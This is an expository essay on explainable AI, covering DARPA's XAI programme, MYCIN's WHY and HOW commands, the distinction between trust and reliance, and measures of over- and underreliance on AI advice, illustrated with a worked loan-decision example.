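# Machines That Explain Themselves: Natural Communication and Calibrated Trust

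## The goal of machines that explain themselves

Explainable artificial intelligence is a research field that aims to build computer systems that can give people reasons for their outputs. Typically, the system advises someone who makes the final decision, such as a doctor choosing a drug or a bank officer considering a loan. In the broad sense, an explanation is any answer the system gives to "why?" about its output, whether or not the answer describes how the system produced it. Since the 1970s, designers have hoped that a machine with this ability could talk with people naturally, and that people would trust it as much as it deserves and no more. But an explanation might make a person more likely to agree with the machine without helping them notice when it is wrong.

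### Three waves of AI

The best-known version of this hope came in the 2010s from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. Its managers divided the history of AI into three waves. In the first, experts write down what they know as rules. John Launchbury, who directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office, gave the example of tax software, in which lawyers and accountants turn the tax code into rules that the program applies to a person's figures. Such programs reason well about narrow problems, but they don't learn and they handle uncertainty badly. In DARPA's 2004 desert race for driverless cars, no car got further than eight miles, and the vision systems had trouble telling a shadow from a rock.

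Five cars finished the course a year later, and Launchbury credited the change to machine learning. In this second wave, statistical learning, engineers fit a model to many examples instead of writing rules. He called the resulting systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". In one well-known case, an engineer distorted a photograph of a panda in a way people couldn't see, and a vision system classified it as a gibbon with 99% certainty.

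DARPA named the third wave "contextual adaptation". Its systems would build explanatory models of the things they deal with, and would learn and reason as they met new situations. Two slide decks, Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA* and agency director Prabhakar's *Powerful But Limited*, both add "natural communication among machines and people". Launchbury used a picture of a cat as an illustration. If asked why it labelled the picture "cat", a second-wave system could at best report that "cat" had the highest probability in its calculations. People would rather hear that the animal has ears, paws and fur.

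Both sets of slides list natural communication next to explanatory models, but neither defines it or argues that an explanatory model would produce it. The idea nevertheless became official strategy. DARPA (2018) announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion to give machines "human-like communication and reasoning capabilities" and create "more trusting" partnerships with them.

### What DARPA's programme promised and found

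DARPA's Explainable AI programme aimed for better-placed trust, not simply more of it. According to XAITK, the website for the programme's software, DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and funded the research from 2017 to 2021. The call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Early rule-based programs could print a trace of their inference steps, which served as raw material for an explanation. The methods that replaced them worked much better but formed their own representations of the world, which people could not read. DARPA therefore asked for learning methods that people could understand and that stayed accurate, and for an interface with an "explanation dialog" in which a user could probe the reasons further.

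Gunning, who managed the programme, expressed its purpose as six questions a user might ask a machine. The user asks "Why did you do that?", why the machine did not choose differently, when it does well, when it goes wrong, when it deserves trust, and "How do I correct an error?" Answers to all six would let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners. Some of the questions are much harder than others. A system might answer "Why did you do that?" from a single case, but to answer "When do you fail?" it needs a reliable account of its errors across many cases, including kinds it has never encountered.

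DARPA funded eleven teams to build systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes a plan in which each team would have people do a task with and without explanations. The researchers would measure how satisfied users were, how well they could predict the system, how well they did the task, and whether they knew when to trust its recommendations. These measures are sensible, but they explicitly include an explanation's accuracy only as something for users to rate, and users who cannot see inside the system are in a poor position to judge it.

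By July 2021 the programme's user studies had involved 12,700 people, 1,900 of them in researcher-guided sessions. Turek listed DARPA's lessons from these studies that month in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a talk at the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Workshop* (2021). Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. Letting users advise the system, as a Berkeley team did with a self-driving car, raised trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved.

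The finding about errors is encouraging because users need help when the system gives a wrong answer. But Turek's slide states it in a single line without figures, and cites a 2019 report on the programme's first phase. The findings on preference and increased trust are less encouraging, since one would expect both if explanations merely made people more agreeable.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes the experience of one of the eleven teams in more detail. The team paired players of the strategy game StarCraft II with an AI helper that was useful in some situations and harmful in others. The players did the task alone, then with the helper, and then with the helper after studying explanations of its past behaviour. With the explanations, they scored better and better understood when the helper would do well or badly. The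 team found no evidence of significant improvement without the explanations. This supports the hope, though under favourable conditions. The researchers had balanced the game so that knowing the helper's weaknesses would be an advantage, and the players studied the explanations between games, when they had time to think. Even so, many players arrived with badly mistaken ideas of how a game-playing AI works, and these were hard to correct.

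Earlier, the same team had trained an agent, a program that learns by trial and error, to play the arcade game Amidar, and could not explain its behaviour at all. The agent seemed to dodge its enemies skilfully, and the team wanted to produce explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy; had the enemy not been there, it would have kept going". But when the researchers removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, the agent showed no consistent reaction and its score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had learned no general rule about enemies, so the explanation that it was avoiding them would have satisfied most onlookers but been wrong. The researchers compared the agent to an actor who leaves the room because the exit is in the script.

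### An older demand

The demand for machines that explain themselves predates DARPA's involvement. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the early work at Stanford, traces it to a 1973 essay by Gorry. His group at MIT had written a program that gave good advice on acute kidney failure, but he thought this wasn't enough. In his view, for experts to use and improve such a program, it had to give its reasons in terms a physician could understand, so that they could find and correct faulty steps. The Stanford group was then building MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating infections and could show them the rule behind a question it had asked.

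Looking back, the Stanford researchers named five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. These goals can conflict, because a good explanation for debugging exposes mistakes, while one meant to persuade has to convince the user. The researchers had a respectable reason for including persuasion, since physicians are morally and legally responsible for their actions. Physicians should not act on advice they do not understand, but an explanation can persuade them even when the advice is unsound.

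The evidence that users wanted explanations came from a questionnaire survey of 146 physicians, reported in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981). Of the physicians, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were among 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors whom the researchers had approached. The physicians gave their views on eight uses of computers in medicine, 17 possible effects of computer consultants, and 15 abilities that such a system might need. They used a scale from −2 to +2 to rate how far they agreed that a system should have each ability.

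The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions came first, with an average of 1.42. Being portable and available at any time came second, at 1.14. Never making an incorrect diagnosis came next to last, at −0.45, and never making an error in treatment planning scored −0.25. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would accept a system about as good as a human expert if it could justify its advice, but would reject one that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate. They recommended explanations that were "understandable and persuasive", and expected doctors to use a system more if the interaction was more natural.

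The sample was narrow. More than half of the respondents had chosen to take a course on the subject, and nearly all had some tie to one university. Teach and Shortliffe admitted in a footnote that they could not generalise with certainty, though in their recommendations they saw no reason to expect a national survey to differ much. A larger limit is that a questionnaire could show what physicians said they wanted from a consultant program, but not how explanations would affect their decisions. The two main results make that effect more important to understand, because doctors who tolerate some wrong diagnoses, as these did, need a way to recognise them, and the survey does not show whether an explanation would provide one.

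### Models and their explanations

Explanations now come from two quite different kinds of system, and a loan application can illustrate both. Suppose an applicant earns £28,000 a year and has missed two credit card payments.

A **predictive model** is trained for one task and outputs a label or a number. Here it might output a 35% risk of default and the label "decline". A **feature attribution** is an explanation of how much each input pushed the output one way or the other. It might start from an average applicant's risk of 15%, add 15 points for the missed payments and 8 for the low income, and subtract 3 for a long time in the same job, which gives the 35%.

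A **counterfactual explanation** names a change in the inputs that would have altered the output. For example, the model would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been £34,000. Usually many different changes would have worked, as Druce and colleagues found with their game-playing agents. One large change may be enough, or several small ones together, so somebody has to choose which to mention. Druce and colleagues recall an old philosophical example in which flowers die because nobody watered them. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but only the gardener's failure strikes people as an explanation. Programming that sense of relevance into a machine was an open research problem when they wrote.

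A **language model** is a system trained to produce text. In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Turek described the underlying task as predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Given the same application, a language model can write "decline" followed by a paragraph of reasons in ordinary English. Many language models also write a **reasoning trace**, or chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Here, it might compare the monthly repayment with the applicant's income. The bank officer can then ask about the missed payments and get a reply. This is a conversational explanation, which the user can question and follow up.

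Language models do not fit neatly into DARPA's scheme. They converse fluently, as third-wave systems were supposed to, but engineers build them with the second wave's method, statistical training on large amounts of data. Some researchers argue that a system can only become very good at predicting text by forming a model of the world that the text describes. Even if they are right, such a model would not give the system a record of why it produced a particular answer. The case for explanation requires systems to describe their reasons both fluently and correctly, and they can do one without the other.

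### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the hope is an argument with five premises:

1. A system that can explain its reasoning can converse with people about it.
2. The explanations it gives are true of it.
3. Users learn from these explanations, both when the system is right and when it is wrong.
4. Users adjust their reliance accordingly, accepting the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones.
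5. Their decisions improve as a result.

Gunning and Aha drew a similar chain for DARPA's programme, in which an explanation helps the user understand the system, and that understanding leads to better performance, appropriate trust and appropriate use. If any premise is false, the argument gives no reason to expect better decisions, though they may still improve for some other reason, perhaps because reading an explanation slows people down.

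The bank officer could lose the benefit at any point. The system may only print a chart and be unable to answer when she asks about the missed payments. Its explanation may be false, citing those payments when the recommendation was based on the applicant's postcode. The explanation may be true but sound as convincing for bad recommendations as for good ones. She may see that a recommendation is doubtful and follow it anyway because she is busy. Or she may overrule it and make a worse loan than the model would have made.

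## Trust, reliance and calibration

Anyone arguing for explanation has to distinguish trusting a model from relying on it, although the two mean much the same in everyday speech. An explanation can change what a bank officer thinks of a loan model, what she does with its recommendations and how often she ends up right, and a change in one of these is weak evidence of a change in the others.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

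The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on organisations. In 1995 Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", so trust in this sense is needed only when the truster has something to lose. The willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them.

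Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, defined trust, in machines as well as people, as the attitude that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. They called trust an attitude rather than a willingness because they drew on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. A researcher who treats reliance as trust will mistake the effects of workload or self-confidence for effects of trust.

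Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. Suppose the officer thinks the loan model is poor, but the bank requires her to follow it unless a manager approves an exception. She relies on it without trusting it. Her colleague thinks the model is excellent and trusts it, but he ignores its recommendation on one application because he knows that the applicant's employer has just closed. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who distrusts a human bank adviser but still follows the advice because it is the best option available. Lee and See add that operators may trust an automatic system but not use it, because they have no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

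Overreliance means accepting a system's wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting its correct ones. The older literature on automation calls these misuse and disuse, and Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

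Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, observe that people rarely overrely on purpose. A programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole usually hasn't decided to hand over responsibility. Ibrahim and colleagues also use "overreliance" more broadly, for delegating something people should have kept for themselves, such as a decision about a relationship or a career. That kind of overreliance may matter a good deal, but it is hard to measure because there are no known correct answers to compare against.

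### Calibrated and warranted trust

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also define resolution, which is how much trust changes when reliability does. A person who trusts a system that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Functional specificity is how far a person distinguishes between the system's functions and modes in deciding how much to trust it.

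Without these finer properties, calibration is a weak standard. Suppose the loan model is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 50% of self-employed ones, and two-thirds of all applicants are salaried. The model is then right 80% of the time overall. An officer who trusts it to be right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated to the model as a whole but does not know which recommendations to doubt.

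Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly only half the time, which is no better than guessing. Its errors follow a pattern, and an explanation that reveals the pattern lets users anticipate when the model will be right, even though its accuracy stays the same. On their account, trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They also argue that trust always concerns a particular "contract", such as being accurate or not discriminating by race, and that a system may be able to fulfil one contract but not another.

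A user's trust can match a system's ability by luck. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call trust **warranted** only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. Their example is a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. Well-funded developers tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, but a good interface does not make a model's predictions accurate. The user would trust the model just as much if its accuracy collapsed, so the trust is unwarranted even if the model always performs well.

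The definition suggests a test in which an experimenter measures how much people trust a model, makes the model worse or better, and measures their trust again. The more their trust changes with the model's real ability, the more of it was warranted. But in practice, people can respond only to changes they can notice. Someone who never learns how the loans turned out may keep the same level of trust through no fault of her own.

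A system's trustworthiness can produce trust in two ways, which Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic trust arises when the user understands how the system really reasons and finds that it matches her idea of good reasoning. Their analogy is a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from tests and past performance, as with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. Explanations support intrinsic trust, so the argument for them needs its second premise, that explanations are true of the system. If the officer approves of reasoning that the model never used, her trust does not come from its real reasoning. On this account distrust can also be warranted, and it is a good result when a system is bad at what the user needs.

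### Can anyone trust a machine?

The philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trust and reliance, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), gives a reason to reject the phrase "trust in AI" altogether. "Reliance" here means the attitude of counting on something, not the behaviour of accepting an output. As Jacovi and colleagues present the distinction, we rely on inanimate objects, such as a stool to hold our weight. We may feel betrayed when our trust fails us, but not when a stool breaks, because we never credited the stool with intentions. From this one can argue that we can only fully trust someone who could betray us, and that betrayal requires intentions. On this view, the officer can count on a loan model as she counts on her chair, but she cannot trust it because it has no intentions, and "calibrated trust" is a confused name for something else.

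Jacovi and colleagues reply that people attribute intentions to AI systems, so users' attitude is closer to trust in a person than to reliance on a stool. This is probably true of people, but it does not answer the objection. A philosopher could agree that users feel betrayed by software and still say they are mistaken. Jacovi and colleagues themselves accept that an AI has no real intent.

A better reply is to concede that "trust" may be the wrong word and show that the argument doesn't depend on it. Lee and See's definition requires only that a person expects help with her goals, under uncertainty and with something at stake. The officer can expect a model to help her in this way without supposing that it wishes her well. Calibration requires only that her expectation can be too high or too low, and that an explanation can raise or lower it. All five premises still hold if the attitude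 is called "confidence" instead.

The objection does help settle who is to blame. If a bank knowingly installs a bad model, the bank, not the model, may well have betrayed the applicants. Jacovi and colleagues likewise classify trust based on faith in a developer as trust between people, by proxy. The objection also exposes a weakness in how researchers measure trust. One of the four statements that Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate was "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". A sensible participant could consider the software reliable and still reject that statement, because software has no one's interests in mind.

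### What questionnaires miss

The usual questionnaire asks people at the end of a session how far they agree with a few such statements. Their answers give one overall impression, but people decide case by case whether to rely on advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, average trust was 4.45 on a seven-point scale without explanations and 4.40 with them, so a researcher who looked only at trust would have concluded that the explanations had no effect. But participants who began with a wrong answer and then received correct advice switched to it 38.9% of the time with explanations and 29.6% without, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

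In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who rated themselves as more inclined to rely on the system also followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Statistically, these ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. The correlation does not show whether they were right to follow it.

In many experiments, participants also have nothing at stake. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, since trust requires that the user could lose something if the model is wrong. A trust rating also cannot show what caused it, so it cannot distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust.

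*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. It concluded that impressions such as trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on a system appropriately. Some researchers instead measure intended reliance by asking participants whether they would use the system for later tasks. This is closer to behaviour, but it is still self-reported rather than observed.

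Observational studies also have gaps. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined records of real conversations with language models, including 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these exchanges, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. The records do not show whether those users were right to object, or whether users who moved on had believed the answer or looked it up elsewhere. To measure appropriate reliance, a researcher needs to know both what the user did and whether the system was right.

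### Scoring what users accept

In an experiment with known right answers, this is simple to arrange. Participants see a series of answers from the system, accept or reject each one, and the experimenter counts. Let *p* be the share of the system's answers that are right, *R* the share of its right answers that the user accepts, and *W* the share of its wrong answers that the user accepts. The main measures are then:

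- **Acceptance of right answers** = *R* = right answers accepted ÷ all right answers. Underreliance is what is missing from 100%.
- **Acceptance of wrong answers** = *W* = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers. This is the rate of overreliance.
- **Discrimination** = *R* − *W*. It is 100 points for a perfect judge and zero for a user who accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones.
- **False trust** = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted = (1 − *p*)*W* ÷ [*pR* + (1 − *p*)*W*].
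- **Correct judgments** = right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected, as a share of all answers = *pR* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *W*).

The definition of false trust comes from Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. False trust is a property of the user's judgments, although they call it a form of trust. In practice, it measures how likely a recommendation is to be wrong if the officer has approved it. They warn against using this measure alone, because a user can avoid false trust by refusing to believe anything.

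In a yes-or-no decision, a user who correctly judges whether an answer is right also makes the correct final decision, since rejecting a wrong "decline" means choosing "approve". With more than two options, a user can correctly reject a wrong answer and then choose another wrong one.

### A worked example

Suppose the loan model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, the officer accepts 60 of the 80 right recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The bank then tries persuasive explanations, which make every recommendation sound good, and informative explanations, which sound much less convincing when the recommendation is wrong.

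| | Right accepted (of 80) | Wrong accepted (of 20) | Discrimination | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 25 points | 14% | 70 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 | 18 | 0 points | 20% | 74 |
| Informative explanation | 72 | 4 | 70 points | 5% | 88 |

The informative explanation is better on every measure. With the persuasive explanation, the officer can no longer tell good recommendations from bad and accepts 90% of both. Her correct judgments still rise from 70 to 74, so a bank that recorded only her accuracy would consider the explanation a success.

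The officer accepts 12 more right recommendations and 8 more wrong ones, a net gain of 4, because the model is right much more often than it is wrong. She would have done even better by accepting every recommendation without looking, which would have given her 80.

If the model is right only half the time and the officer's acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations stay the same, the persuasive explanation makes her less accurate. Without explanations, she accepts 75% of the right recommendations and rejects 50% of the wrong ones, so 62.5% of her judgments are correct. With the persuasive explanation, she accepts 90% of the right ones and rejects 10% of the wrong ones, so 50% are correct. The earlier gain of 4 percentage points has become a loss of 12.5. At these acceptance rates, the explanation raises her accuracy, and so looks helpful, only when the model is right more than about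 73% of the time.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove the general result. If a user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and accepts a share *A* of them, the expected share of correct decisions is

(1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*A*.

As long as the system is right more than half the time, this rises steadily with *A*, so anything that makes such users accept more answers will improve their accuracy, though never beyond that of the system alone. The formula also shows why matching one's acceptance rate to the system's reliability is not enough. A user who accepts a random 70% of the answers from a system that is right 70% of the time will be right only 58% of the time.

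This can happen in real experiments. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper cautions against concluding that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

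An experiment's result therefore depends partly on *p*, the share of the system's answers that are right, which the experimenter chooses. Palod and colleagues showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones, reasoning that every kind of explanation would appear to work with a nearly perfect system. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier that was right 86% of the time, but selected cases so that half of its advice was wrong. When *p* is one half, the share of correct judgments is 50% plus half the discrimination score, so an explanation that increases acceptance of right and wrong answers equally does not change the share of correct judgments.

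A study in which the model is wrong half the time is less realistic. The example assumed that the officer's habits stay the same when the model gets worse, but they may change. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people tended to overrely on highly skilled systems and underrely on less skilled ones. Participants who see an error in every other case may become warier than they would be at work with a system that is usually right.

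The model's accuracy also affects false trust. In the example, false trust without explanations rises from 14% to 40% when the model gets worse, although the officer behaves exactly as before. Comparing false trust between experiments makes little sense unless the systems were equally accurate.

Discrimination avoids this defect but can mislead in another way. Suppose a warning label lowers acceptance of right answers from 75% to 70% and of wrong answers from 50% to 30%. Discrimination rises from 25 to 40 percentage points. But if the system is right 95% of the time, correct judgments fall from about 74% to 70%, because there are few wrong answers to reject. Whether the label is worth having depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. Reports of experiments should therefore give both acceptance rates and the system's accuracy, so that readers can calculate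 the other measures.

### Answers before and after advice

Researchers do not agree on when reliance is excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) mentions three possible criteria. Under the first, people overrely if they accept a larger share of answers than the system gets right. The officer without explanations does not overrely by this standard, since she accepts 70% of recommendations from a model that is right 80% of the time, even though she accepts half of its mistakes. Under the second, people overrely if they accept wrong answers more often than right ones, and even the officer with the persuasive explanation does not do that. The third compares how often people give up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they give up a wrong answer for right advice, which requires knowing what they would have answered alone.

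Schemmer and colleagues built their measures on this last idea. The participant first answers without help, then sees the advice, and then answers again. This separates influence from coincidence: an officer who accepts a correct recommendation may simply have reached the same conclusion herself. They therefore leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

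- **Relative AI reliance** = cases in which the user was wrong, received right advice and switched to it ÷ all cases in which the user was wrong and received right advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** = cases in which the user was right, received wrong advice and kept her answer ÷ all cases in which the user was right and received wrong advice.

If the officer was wrong and the model right in 25 cases, and she changed her mind in 10 of them, her relative AI reliance is 40%. If she was right and the model wrong in 12 cases, and she held firm in 9, her relative self-reliance is 75%. Someone who always follows the model's advice has 100% relative AI reliance and 0% relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. An explanation that improves one ratio without lowering the other does more than make people agree with the model more often.

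Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to reach 100% on both measures, because some of a system's errors are random and nobody can spot an error that follows no pattern. If all errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow the system if it was better than the user on average, and never follow it if it was worse. Judging case by case helps only when some errors are systematic. They therefore define reliance as appropriate when people and the system together perform better than either would alone.

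The terminology is still unsettled. Raees and Papangelis compare three ways of classifying the possible outcomes. When a user starts with a wrong answer and switches to the system's right one, the traditional scheme classifies this as "appropriate reliance", Schemmer and colleagues' scheme as "correct AI reliance", and a third scheme, which focuses on the technology's influence over the user, as "beneficial over-reliance". Anyone comparing "overreliance" figures from different papers should check the definitions first.

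Asking people to answer before they see the advice has become the standard method, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used it. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study decisions in which people see the advice from the start, because much real work is like that; a bank officer usually sees the application and the recommendation on the same screen. Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that people who have committed to an answer may stick to it. The two-stage method may make people look more independent than they would be at work.

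In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a more basic criticism. Defining appropriate reliance as accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones judges people by whether the AI was right, which they could not know when they decided. The definition also leads to contradictions. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, it seems that they should have relied on it more, but researchers who examine such results often find that most of the loss came from accepting the AI's mistakes, which the definition counts as overreliance.

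Their alternative starts from an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the system's answer, and knows how likely each answer is to be right. The person's reliance level is the probability that she follows the system when it disagrees with her, and she overrelies if this is higher than the ideal decision-maker's level. She can fall short of the ideal by following the system too often or too seldom, or by following it in the wrong cases. Suppose the ideal decision-maker would score 92, and the person scores 83 with the system's help. If an ideal decision-maker who had to follow the system exactly as often as she does would score 90, then 2 of the 9 points she loses come from how often she follows the system, and 7 from which cases she follows it in. Persuading her to follow the system more or less often could therefore recover at most 2 points.

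In this framework, the ideal decision-maker already draws everything useful from the case and the recommendation, so an explanation derived from them would not change her choice. Explanations can therefore help real people only by making up for what they overlook in the case or do not know about the system.

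## What makes communication with a machine natural

The argument's first premise is that a system that can explain its reasoning can converse with people about it. Whether such conversation is the "natural communication" that DARPA hoped for depends on the meaning of "natural," which people use in three senses.

### Three senses of "natural"

Consider again the loan applicant with two missed card payments and a 35% predicted risk of default. The bank refuses anyone above 25%. The bank officer approved another applicant with the same income that morning, so she asks the system why it recommended refusing this one.

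A system can communicate naturally by using **ordinary language**. A bank's loan program might reply, "Declined: predicted risk of default is 35%, and the limit is 25%." Anyone who reads English can follow that, whereas a table of the model's internal weights would mean nothing to most bank staff. But the program may print the same sentence whatever the user asks next.

A system can also be natural because it takes part in **cooperative conversation**, which means answering the question the person meant, taking follow-ups and repairing misunderstandings. The officer wants to understand the difference between two applicants, so a cooperative reply would tell her that the other applicant had missed no payments. If she then types "And if she'd only missed one?", the system has to connect "she" to the refused applicant and treat the question as hypothetical. Little of this requires sentences.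 A screen that highlights the differences when the officer selects both applications would also answer the question she meant.

Finally, a system can have a **human-like manner**, with warmth, small talk and pauses that imitate typing. For example, it might show three pulsing dots before replying, "Hi Priya! Great question, these cases are never easy. Her predicted risk was 35%." The greeting and the dots may make the exchange more pleasant, but they contain no information about the loan.

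Modern chatbots usually combine all three, so it is easy to credit one with the effects of another. Cooperative conversation matters most to the argument for explanation, because it could help the officer learn the reasons she needs.

### What cooperation requires

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that people understand each other by assuming that the other person is cooperating, and he set out what they assume in a series of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. They should not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. They should be relevant, clear, brief and orderly. A reply that lists all 40 inputs to a loan model breaks the maxim of quantity, even if every number is correct.

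The assumption of cooperation lets listeners learn more than the words state. If the officer asks why the model rejected an applicant and reads "She missed two card payments", the officer will conclude that the missed payments made the difference, since otherwise there would be no point in mentioning them. If the model actually relied on the applicant's postcode, the sentence is still true but the officer's conclusion is false, and comparing the sentence with the application would not reveal the problem. The more closely a machine's replies resemble cooperative talk, the more of these conclusions people are likely to draw, whether or not anything in the machine justifies them.

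The psychologist Denis Hilton applied Grice's ideas to explanation in *Conversational Processes and Causal Explanation* (1990). He pointed out that someone explains something *to someone*, so the explainer has to find the causes of an event and then pick out the ones that resolve the listener's puzzle, which usually has the form "why this rather than that?"

The officer's question could imply any of several such contrasts. If she means "why this applicant rather than this morning's?", the answer is the missed payments. If she means "why now, when we lent to her two years ago?", the answer may be that the bank has since lowered its limit. If she means "why refuse her rather than offer a smaller loan?", the answer may be that the system has only two options. A feature attribution that starts from the average applicant explains why the risk is 35% rather than 15%, which may not be what she asked.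 Similarly, in Launchbury's example, ears, paws and fur explain why a picture shows a cat rather than a chair, but not why it shows a cat rather than a fox.

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) surveys research on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science for the designers of AI systems. Miller complained that most designers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. The research suggests that people want an explanation to say why one thing happened rather than another, and expect it to give one or two causes instead of all of them. They also find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and adjust their own explanations to what they think the listener already believes.

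Designers can learn a lot from this about what people ask for and accept from one another, but much less about what helps people notice a mistake. Selecting causes could even make mistakes harder to notice. A bank officer would find the missed payments and the low income the most natural causes, but a short answer that names only those leaves out the postcode, which she would most need to know about.

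Hilton and Miller explain how to choose a good answer, but the listener can still misunderstand it. In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan describe how people in conversation build up **common ground**, the knowledge and assumptions they share and know that they share. What a speaker says becomes part of the common ground only after the listener gives some sign of having understood it, and the two continue until both believe that she has understood well enough for their present purposes. A sensible next question is a stronger sign of understanding than "OK".

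Suppose the officer reads that the applicant has a 35% risk of default and replies, "So there's a one in three chance we never see the money again?" The bank may count a loan as in default once payments are 90 days late, and many such borrowers eventually pay. A cooperative partner would notice the misunderstanding from her reply and correct it, but a printed report can't respond to her. Clark and Brennan also pointed out that each medium makes some of this work easier and some of it harder. In a text chat, the officer can scroll back and reread, but her partner can't see when she looks confused.

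### Moving through MYCIN's rules

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN, the program that advised doctors on infections, offered a limited form of cooperative conversation in the 1970s. MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as rules, each with conditions and a conclusion. Under one rule, if an organism was gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and round, there was strong evidence, rated 0.8, that it was *Neisseria*.

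MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could determine the organism's identity. Each condition in those rules became a smaller goal, which MYCIN pursued with further rules or by asking the doctor. As it worked, it stored these goals in a tree. For each goal, the tree recorded what MYCIN had asked, which rules it had tried, whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed.

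The commands WHY and HOW let the doctor move around this tree. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. The program went up one level and printed the goal there, to determine the organism's category, and the rule that connected the question to that goal. It listed the conditions it had already established: the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Then it printed the rest of the rule, which was that if the patient had *not* caught the infection in hospital, there was strong evidence that the organism belonged to a particular family of bacteria.

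A second WHY went up another level, and MYCIN replied that it needed the category to identify the organism. HOW went down instead, so when the doctor asked how the program had established that the organism could live with or without oxygen, it named the rule it had used. When the doctor asked how it knew the result of the staining test, MYCIN answered "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered.

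"Why?" can mean many things. To avoid having to interpret it, MYCIN's developers gave WHY a single meaning, "why is it important to determine this?", and had the program print that reading before it answered. This was a simple form of grounding, since a doctor who had meant something else could at least see the mismatch.

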